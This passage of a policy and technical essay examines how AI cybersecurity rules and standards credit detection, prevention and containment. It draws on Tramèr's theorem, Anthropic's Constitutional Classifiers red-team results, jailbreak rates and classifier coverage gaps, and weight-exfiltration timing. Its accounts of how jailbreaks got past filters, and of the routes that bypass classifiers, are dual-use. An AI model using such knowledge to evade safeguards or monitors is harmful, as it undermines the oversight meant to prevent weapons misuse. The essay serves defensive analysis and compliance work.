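Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties to mitigate risks and to report incidents are separate, so meeting one does not satisfy the other.

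Recital 115 lists the threats that the cybersecurity duty is meant to address. Nolte and colleagues observe that the list includes both model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, so it covers jailbreaks as well as stolen weights. They also ask whether "adequate" protection under Article 55 is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, which suggests that the difference in the English version is an accident of drafting, although "adequate" might mean a lower standard in ordinary English.

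The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast the Act's limited attention to malicious misuse with the extensive measures in the code.

Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company's safety mitigations must be appropriate and hold up sufficiently under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or attempts to remove safeguards by further training. The chapter's examples include training a model to refuse, filtering its training data, monitoring and filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. This list mixes prevention, detection and containment without ranking them. The company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it defined beforehand, with a margin for error.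 Detection can therefore count toward meeting those criteria if the company can show that detection lowers the risk.

The drawback is that companies write much of their own test. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving providers broad discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. For instance, a company could make its monitoring look more effective by assuming an attacker who works slowly and uses only one account.

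The code is more specific about protecting model weights. A signatory must name the attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It then applies a list of measures, or substitutes others that achieve the same objectives. These provisions come closer than Article 15 to supplying an attacker model.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five. These deadlines help officials respond to the consequences, but they are too long to help stop an attack that lasts a few hours.

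### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The requirements apply "where applicable", based on a risk assessment. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, control access to the products, limit the impact of incidents and provide security updates. Products must also record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it.

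Because these are separate requirements, monitoring does not compensate for shipping a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. It is less clear how that rule applies to language models. If every published jailbreak counted as such a vulnerability, hardly any model could be sold in Europe. A manufacturer would probably argue that a jailbreak is exploitable only if it leads to a real loss in that product. Under that reading, the assessment would still have to consider containment.

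The monitoring requirement includes a user opt-out, which makes sense for a household camera or a personal laptop. But because of the opt-out, a manufacturer cannot assume that every copy of its product is reporting attacks. An attacker who controls the device would also turn the reporting off.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product covered by both that law and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 calls for. Generic monitoring of files and logins is therefore not enough, because the manufacturer must also deal with poisoned data and adversarial inputs. An assistant available only through a website would generally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products and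 covers remote services mainly where a product depends on them.

The AI Act contains a similar shortcut for certificates issued under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The first scheme under that law builds on Common Criteria, so points for attack potential could eventually help show compliance with Article 15, insofar as the certificate covers that article's requirements.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

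The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow it and "should" for recommendations. Under Provision 2.2, developers and operators shall ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The provision does not specify an attacker, and read alone it could mean that every attack has to fail.

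Other provisions make that reading hard to defend. Provision 3.4 acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. Operators may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. Developers who offer an API shall apply controls against attacks made through it, such as rate limits. Organisations shall create, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans, and a separate principle covers monitoring.

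The UK government has made most of these duties cumulative, so an organisation has to both design its system to withstand attacks and have a recovery plan, however good either one is. The code doesn't specify how much recovery can make up for weak resistance. Its recommendation that operators be able to restore a "known good state" helps if someone has poisoned a model or changed its settings, but not if a user has already copied a dangerous answer.

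ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's broad structure of principles across a system's life. A product that meets a European Standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement of the AI Act only if the Commission has also cited that standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

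### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

*prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is intended to give Article 15(5) that kind of detail. Its structure favours the cumulative reading. The draft has separate clauses headed prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control for each of data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

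The definitions clarify "control", one of the vaguer verbs, as a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of attacks over time. This is close to containment but also covers measures that take effect later. Detecting attacks includes identifying attempts, so an alarm for failed attacks would qualify. A note explains that a measure can prevent, detect, respond to, resolve *or* control attacks. The note describes what a single measure can do, not what the whole set must achieve, so the "or" doesn't show that a company can treat the five as alternatives.

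Elsewhere the draft is more flexible. A provider can apply alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. The draft also acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it defines such a risk as the combination of a loss's size and its probability. Under that definition, a control can reduce the risk by making the loss from a successful attack smaller, even if such an attack remains just as likely.

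The draft also has testing clauses on what attackers know and on acceptance criteria. These could matter more than the five headings, because a detector tends to look better than it is when it is tested only against attacks not designed to evade it. CEN and CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection, but the draft covers the threats particular to generative AI in a single clause of about a page, compared with roughly eleven pages for the other attacks.

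### What is in force

| Instrument | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on models with systemic risk | Has applied since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Published in July 2025 |
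| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on products with digital elements | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Published on 31 January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Published by January 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 15, because harmonised standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so they will not move again automatically if the standards are late. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with special rules for those that public authorities use. A company that sells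 recruitment software in 2027 may therefore never have to show under Article 15(5) that it detects or prevents attacks, provided it does not significantly change the design.

The harmonised standards for the AI Act are late. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot newspaper article, summarises a European Parliament research briefing on the delays. The standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025. According to the article, a standard for quality-management systems came out in October 2026, while the others remained in development. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, this was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and it creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. An undated Luxembourg government fact sheet, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*,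 lists the quality-management standard as published and prEN 18282 as still under development.

The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments on prEN 18282 until 15 July, but those comments may not affect the first published version. As an exceptional measure to speed up work on AI, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip its final vote, with the comments left for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes that route, objections that it gives detection too much or too little credit would not be addressed until that edition.

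Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act have only begun to appear. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Three older schemes

Other industries have been crediting controls that do not prevent a failure for decades, and they attach conditions that the AI texts mostly lack.

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that hold encryption keys. At level 2 of the standard's four security levels, a physical module needs tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks when somebody opens the case. The seal helps only if someone inspects it and can replace the keys before a thief uses them, because it does not stop the thief or raise an alarm.

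At level 3, opening a cover or door must trigger circuits that erase the unprotected secrets. At level 4, detection must surround the whole module, so that drilling through the side also triggers erasure. The standard requires erasure to be fast enough that an attacker cannot recover the secrets while it is under way, and the circuits must keep working for as long as there are secrets to protect.

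So a module whose case can be broken open gets a low level if the break leaves a visible mark, and a high one if the break triggers a circuit that destroys the keys in time. An overnight review of chat logs is more like the seal. The erasing circuit has no close equivalent for a chat assistant, because a company cannot erase an answer from a user's notes. Stored model weights are a closer match, because a company could destroy the decryption keys when it detects an intruder, though this works only if the intruder hasn't already copied the weights in readable form. Someone who only wants to disable a module can also trigger an automatic response of this kind on purpose.

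PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data, allows a compensating control when an organisation has a genuine technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written. For example, an organisation that can't patch an old payment server might put it on an isolated network that accepts only approved connections and have staff watch the traffic. The organisation must document the constraint, the objective of the original requirement, the added risk, and how it tested and will maintain the control. An assessor reviews this, and the organisation must repeat the process at each annual assessment.

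Under PCI DSS, a substitute control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and go beyond what the standard already requires. If the standard already requires an organisation to keep server logs, for example, those logs cannot also compensate for a missing patch.

That last condition is the most useful one for AI rules because it prevents double counting. Article 15(5) already requires detection and response where appropriate. Under the PCI DSS approach, a provider could not offset a weak model with the ordinary monitoring already expected of everybody. It would need an extra control, such as faster review or verified identities, and evidence that this control gave comparable protection. The provision for alternative measures in prEN 18282 calls for a justification but does not include this condition.

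PCI DSS also allows no alternative to some requirements. The standard offers a second route for organisations that want to meet an objective in their own way, but they can't use it for the rule against keeping cards' security codes after a payment has gone through. An organisation may not keep the codes, however good its monitoring is. This resembles leaving a dangerous capability out of a model.

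IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, goes furthest in turning detection into a number. Suppose that a controller for an industrial press fails at a rate of 1,000 times per billion hours of operation. Of these failures, 400 are safe, because they stop the press. Another 540 are dangerous, but the controller's self-tests detect them. The remaining 60 are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is

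(400 + 540) / (400 + 540 + 60) = 94%.

The standard counts detected dangerous failures together with safe ones because it assumes the controller will respond, for example by stopping the press. Without the self-tests, all 600 dangerous failures would be undetected and the fraction would be 40%. Under the standard's usual compliance route, a complex component with no backup cannot be used in a safety function if its fraction is 40%, but at 94% it can be used up to the second of four safety integrity levels.

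If a component has no backup and is in frequent or continuous use, the time between self-tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state must also generally be shorter than the time in which a fault could cause an accident. For example, if a press can crush a hand half a second after a fault, a self-test that runs once a minute does not count toward the requirement.

The standard also does not rely entirely on the calculated failure rate. Sixty dangerous undetected failures per billion hours would, by itself, fall within the range for level 3, but the limit for complex components without a backup keeps the controller at level 2. This limit guards against overconfidence in the estimate.

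### Hardware faults do not look for gaps

The self-tests in the example catch 540 of 600 dangerous failures, or 90%. A company might claim the same credit for an AI monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests in a test.

The calculation works for the press because its faults are random. A contact wears the same way whether or not the self-tests can detect the resulting fault, so engineers can estimate how often each part fails and reasonably expect the undetected share to stay near 10%. But an attacker who finds a gap in a monitor will use it every time. If half of all attackers have found a gap and always get through, while the rest are caught 90% of the time, the monitor misses 55% of attacks. If all of them have found one, it misses every attack. In both cases, the monitor would still score 90% on the original test.

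Attackers can also share the gaps they find. A jailbreak posted online is available to every attacker the same day, whereas a fault in one press does not cause other presses to fail in the same way.

In IEC 61508, the safe failure fraction applies only to random hardware failures. Design mistakes and software bugs, which recur whenever the same conditions recur, come under separate requirements for how engineers develop and check a system. A jailbreak is more like a software bug than a worn contact, so a company that applied the 94% to it would be misusing the standard even if nobody were causing the failure on purpose.

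The same difficulty limits how much redundancy, including the backup plans in Article 15(4), can help against attackers. If two detectors each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. Safety engineers already adjust these figures for common causes of failure, such as a power cut that disables both detectors. An attacker can create a common cause deliberately by searching for an input that fools both at once. If every input that fools one also fools the other, the pair misses 10%, the same as one detector alone.

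The timing rules in FIPS 140-3 and IEC 61508 apply to AI much better than the detection percentages do, because a response that arrives after the loss is too late whether a person or a worn part caused the failure. To claim a 90% detection rate, a company would have to test its detector against people who know how it works and are trying to evade it.

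## Detecting and blocking a malicious input

The same test applies to a detector that reads each request and rejects the dangerous ones before the assistant answers. A company may list such a filter under "detect" in its compliance documents, but it counts as prevention, like the output classifier described earlier. A requirement should apply the same standard to it as to a model that resists attacks unaided. If the filter also logs what it blocks, the log is a separate control that can help the company notice people who keep trying.

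Tramèr proved that letting a model reject inputs at most doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand, provided there is a proper measure of distance between inputs and computing time is unlimited. He reports that researchers had largely assumed it was easier to detect that an image had been tampered with than to work out what it originally showed.

### Scoring a model that can reject an input

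A model that can reject inputs has one extra output, written ⊥, which means that it declines to give a label. Tramèr turns the condition for such a model's robustness, given earlier, into a robust risk at distance ε:

R_det(*f*) = E[ max 1{*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* or *f*(*x̂*) ∉ {*y*, ⊥}} ],

where the maximum again runs over every *x̂* within ε of the original input *x*. The model may reject altered versions freely, but rejecting the original counts as a failure, so false alarms raise the score.

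In a hypothetical test on 100 photographs, the detector mislabels 4 of the originals and rejects another 6. For 10 more, an attacker can find an altered version that the detector accepts and mislabels, so the robust risk is 20%. If the designer makes the detector strict enough to stop the attacks on those 10 photographs, but it then rejects 10 more originals, the robust risk is still 20%.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

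Tramèr proves that a detector with robust risk β at distance ε can be converted into a classifier that has no reject option and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs.

The classifier receives an image *x̂*, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from the original, and follows three steps.

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
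2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, search all the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This works because a detector that is robust up to distance ε on an original *x* labels *x* correctly and gives no image within ε of *x* a wrong label. Since *x̂* is well within that distance, its label must be right if the detector accepts it.

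If the detector rejects *x̂*, the search in step 2 will find an accepted image, because the detector accepts *x*, which lies within ε/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different accepted image *x′* first. But *x′* is also within ε/2 of *x̂*, so it is within ε of *x*, and the detector must label it correctly. Either way, the classifier outputs *y*. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε, so its robust risk at ε/2 can't be higher than the detector's at ε.

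Engineers who design error-correcting codes use the same reasoning. In a simple code, the sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. The receiver can correct a single flip by choosing the nearest valid message, so that 010 becomes 000, but after two flips the nearest valid message is the wrong one. In Tramèr's version, the original image corresponds to the valid message and the attacker's alteration to the noise.

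The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the incoming image, then searches within ε/2 of that image for any image the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the incoming image.

Suppose an attacker moves an image *x* by as much as ε and the detector accepts the altered image. The classifier must then give the same label to everything within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway back to *x*. That halfway point is also within ε/2 of *x*, where the classifier is known to be right, so the altered image's label is correct. This robustness comes with false alarms, because the detector rejects any original image close to the boundary between two labels.

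### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary papers about CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One paper presents a classifier that stays correct on 90% of images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The other presents a detector that achieves 90% against changes of up to 8/255. Reviewers in 2022 would have doubted the first paper, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% against changes of up to 4/255. The second paper is harder to judge by instinct, but by the theorem its result implies the first paper's result, so it deserves the same doubt.

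He then applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the model's ordinary error rate. This sum may count some images twice, in which case the implied robustness is even higher than he calculated. For one CIFAR-10 detector the sum was 20% + 19% + 5%, or 44%, which implies a classifier that is right on 56% of images at half the distance. The best classifier he knew of was right on only 10% at that distance. Another detector implied 75%, while the best classifier reached 30%.

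In one paper's tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into another, so any good score for a defense mostly reflects a weak attack.

Only two of the 14 detectors in the survey had claimed results that did not exceed what known classifiers could do. One result implied a classifier with 66% accuracy, when the best known had 79%, and the other implied 30%, when the best known had 55%. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published detectors, including several of these 14.

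These comparisons are old, and better classifiers may have since narrowed some of the gaps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such models, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, a harder condition than the one behind the 79%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models tested under this condition, the newest from 2024. One entry in the March 2026 snapshot used by *Auto-ART* (2026) correctly classified 66.10% of images under attack. A claim of 90% for a detector at 16/255 would still imply a far better classifier than that one.

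Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, give the theorem some independent support. Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy at a distance of 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Different researchers had built the two defences, yet the option to reject inputs increased the distance at which similar accuracy was guaranteed by almost exactly the factor of two that the theorem predicts.

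### Where the theorem stops

The search in step 2 covers far more images than any computer could check, so nobody can use the construction to build a practical classifier. A robust detector might therefore exist even if no *efficient* robust classifier does. Tramèr replies that computing power doesn't seem to be what limits classifiers. Models trained on attacked images, which is the standard method, can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still do much worse on new ones. This suggests that the limit is a shortage of data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector already had. He offers this as evidence rather than proof, and it is the step a defender of detectors should challenge.

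The theorem also requires a measure of distance under which going from *x* to *x′* by way of *x̂* is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure for attacks that place a sticker on an object, the number of adjoining pixels the sticker covers, doesn't meet this requirement.

Text fits the theorem's assumptions even less well. Rewording an entire request can leave its meaning intact, while changing one word can reverse it. Without a distance that reflects changes in meaning, the factor of two has no meaning for a language model, and nobody can use the theorem to calculate how robust a chat filter should be.

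A simpler reason not to give a chat filter an easier test is that blocking a dangerous request is the right answer. An image classifier that rejects a doctored stop sign, by contrast, avoids a mistake but doesn't identify the sign. The filter can only output "allow" or "block", with no safer third option, and the attacker wins by getting "allow". Allowing a disguised dangerous request is therefore an ordinary classification error, whatever the company calls the filter.

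Finally, like robust risk, the theorem applies to one input at a time and does not account for earlier failed attempts. It therefore neither supports nor undermines using a detector to catch people who try repeatedly.

### How a classifier guards a language model

Adding a filter can still help. Assistants perform far below the limit of what is possible, and a second model trained for a single job can do that job much better than the assistant does alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters Anthropic developed to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

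The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The developers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless conversations, so that the classifiers also learn what not to flag, and fine-tune two language models on the result. When the company's view of the threat changes, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

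One of the two models becomes the input classifier. The other, the output classifier, works while the assistant is still writing. After each token *t*ₖ (a word or part of a word) it estimates

p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. In training, each partial answer carries the label of the full answer, which teaches the classifier to recognise where a text is heading. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so the later stages of training score each partial answer by the highest estimate up to that point.

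Detection prevents harm only if the system stops the response in time. In Anthropic's first large red-team exercise, an apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testing only the classifier would have missed this error. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the surrounding software as well.

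In an automated test of a later version, 86% of synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against the assistant alone and 4.4% succeeded against the assistant with classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the test prompts targeted classifiers specifically, but the test did not include an attacker who learned from each refusal and tried something else. Many published detectors passed tests that also lacked such an attacker before adaptive attacks defeated them.

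### What people found when they attacked it

The red-team exercise did have such attackers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons, and told participants how the system worked. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours on the exercise. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not usable as a product.

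Sharma and colleagues used the results to estimate how much the filter would hinder a long project. Their most successful red teamer got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project could not succeed without ten such answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own model, which they call illustrative, is more favorable to the attacker because it includes partial information from the steps without a detailed answer. The arithmetic also treats each step as independent, but someone with a universal jailbreak can use the same method at every step, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on finding one.

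In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 13,960 people tried it and 339 got past the first question. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days. By Anthropic's criteria, one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case.

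Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average leaves out everyone who gave up. All 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or some 925 hours per success. The 925-hour figure is a better guide to what a random skilled attacker faces, while a determined and talented attacker might need closer to 50.

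Participants who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours of work to get the last one. On seven of the eight questions, the extracted answers scored lower on average than an unguarded model's answers, although participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but says it could update them in normal operation.

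Other differences, however, may mean that the challenge overstates how robust the deployed classifiers were. The challenge used earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic went on to deploy. The deployed ones were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to fool. The challenge also covered only chemical weapons, and success rates vary a great deal from one question to another. In the earlier exercise, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest.

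Before release, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on biology. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 dangerous questions with known jailbreak methods. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from earlier red teaming, while the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1%. These results suggest that the new classifiers, though smaller, block old attacks at least as well. But people designed those attacks against an early version, so the results don't show how long the new classifiers would withstand attacks designed for them.

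### The successor classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in the original design, which judged the request and the answer separately. Some requests and answers look harmless separately but are plainly harmful when read together. The paper replaces the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request.

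Reading everything twice with a large model takes a lot of compute, so the final version works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the assistant's internal activity, scores every exchange using almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

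Paid testers attacked four versions of the design. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
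| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then full classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The trend is in the right direction, but the counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. The questions and the bounty terms also changed partway through the series.

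Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row therefore reflects only what the bounty's participants could do in the time they chose to spend.

Every version in the table failed by the worst-case definition, under which it makes no difference that the single flaw in the newest version took 30 hours to find. Those hours matter a great deal if the requirement is about amateurs who need weeks of help. Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and it considered but rejected a reading that required the safeguards to be 100% effective.

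That is a defensible standard for a preventive control, whether or not the control is a detector. A company could apply it equally well to an assistant with no filter, if the assistant's own refusals took as long to defeat.

Anthropic's automated testing supports the earlier point that human hours are becoming a poor measure of an attacker's effort. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes Anvil, a red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, people worked for 430 hours over seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology settings and matched them in the other. Anvil found weaknesses in the classifiers within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms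 humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

These are the company's own results, and an outsider may not have a comparable tool. A defender who finds the flaws first can also use them to retrain the classifiers.

### Requests the classifier never reads

A blocking detector protects only the traffic that passes through it. Citing Anthropic's own risk report, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. However good the classifiers were, they could block nothing in those exchanges, and this gap matters whether or not any contractor misused the model.

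Some gaps are deliberate. After checking an organisation and its security practices, Anthropic may let it use models without the real-time classifiers if its work requires this. An attacker who steals such a customer's access key does not face the classifiers either, so protection depends on the vetting, how well customers guard their keys and how quickly Anthropic notices a leak.

Other controls monitor traffic but don't block it. For instance, Claude now assesses conversations for harm after each reply, but this only flags them for later review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. To claim credit for prevention, a company would have to show which routes to the model its blocking classifiers cover, and test the controls that are supposed to protect each of the other routes.

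## Containment and the time available to respond

A control that only flags an attack can still avert the loss if someone acts on the flag before the attacker finishes. Suppose a clock starts when the attacker first does something a detector could notice. Let *D* be the time until the detector raises an alarm, *R* the further time until the response stops the attack, and *N* the time the attacker needs, counted from the same start, to reach the loss event. Detection and response avert the loss only if

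*D* + *R* < *N*.

After an alarm, the response must be completed within *N* − *D*, the time the attacker still needs. If that is five minutes and the on-call engineer takes twenty to log in, the response will be too late, however good the detector is.

Containment can make *N* longer, for example by capping how fast data can leave a building's computers. Withholding a permission can prevent the loss event by that route altogether, so that stopping it doesn't depend on a timely response. Containment can also reduce a loss without preventing it. If the loss builds up at a steady rate *r*, the attacker gets *r* × (*D* + *R*) before the response takes effect. If a stolen payment card is capped at €500 a day and its owner takes two days to notice and block it, the thief gets about €1,000, however much is in the account.

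### Safes and guards

For decades, manufacturers have sold safes rated by *N*, the time they can resist attack. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives the rating TL-30 to a safe whose door resists testers with hand and power tools for 30 minutes. Only the time when the tools are working counts, so a burglar who stops to rest or change a drill bit needs longer. The rating is based on the assumption that a good enough burglar will get in eventually, so the owner has to supply an alarm and guards who can arrive in under half an hour.

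Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on protecting nuclear sites, expressed this reasoning as a probability. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* sets out the method, which centers on the probability of interruption, the chance that guards responding to an alarm reach the intruder before the intruder finishes.

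A thief breaking into a hypothetical museum needs 10 minutes to cut through the fence, 5 to force a door and 10 to open a display case. Each barrier has a sensor that either sounds when the thief starts on that barrier or does not sound at all.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 25 minutes |
| Door | 80% | 15 minutes |
| Display case | 99% | 10 minutes |

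If the guards take 12 minutes to arrive, only the fence and door sensors can alert them in time. The thief has to slip past both, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%. The sensor on the case is the best in the building, but it triggers too late to help. If the guards take 8 minutes, all three sensors count and the probability rises to 99.9%. If they take 16 minutes, only the fence sensor counts and it falls to 50%.

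Sandia's engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Delay before anyone notices the thief doesn't help the guards. Suppose the museum builds a fence that takes 40 minutes to cut instead of 10. A thief whom the fence sensor misses spends the extra half hour unobserved and still needs 15 minutes after reaching the door. The probability of interruption stays at 90%, unless the longer cutting time makes someone more likely to notice. If the museum instead buys a case that takes 13 minutes to open rather than 10, an alarm from the case's excellent sensor leaves the guards enough time, and the probability rises to 99.9%.

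Real times vary, so comparing averages can make a defence look more reliable than it is. Suppose the thief still needs 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the guards take 12, with a standard deviation of 3. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the guards arrive in time only about 73% of the time. They may then lose the fight, so Sandia's method multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards stop the intruder once they arrive.

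Winn Schwartau, a security writer, applied the idea to computer networks in *Time Based Security* (1999). His rule is that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. If a system has no protection time, it is exposed for the detection time plus the reaction time.

*N* is harder to measure for software. Steel takes time for anyone to cut, but a software barrier may take weeks for an attacker who has to find a flaw and no time for one who already knows it. A delay that depends on difficulty can therefore disappear suddenly. Delays that depend on arithmetic, such as a transfer limit or a compulsory waiting period, are much safer to count on. The other way to satisfy the condition is to make *R* very small, as the key-erasing circuits of FIPS 140-3 do.

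### Model weights

Model weights suit this kind of protection because they are large files, and an attacker who has broken into the network still has to move them out. In May 2025, Anthropic described limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights, calling them preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. Unusual outbound traffic would trigger an alarm, and security systems could then block it.

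Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and outbound traffic is limited to 10 megabytes a second. Copying the weights out would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A security team that needs 6 hours to notice the transfer and 4 more to cut it off would stop it about 18 hours before it finished.

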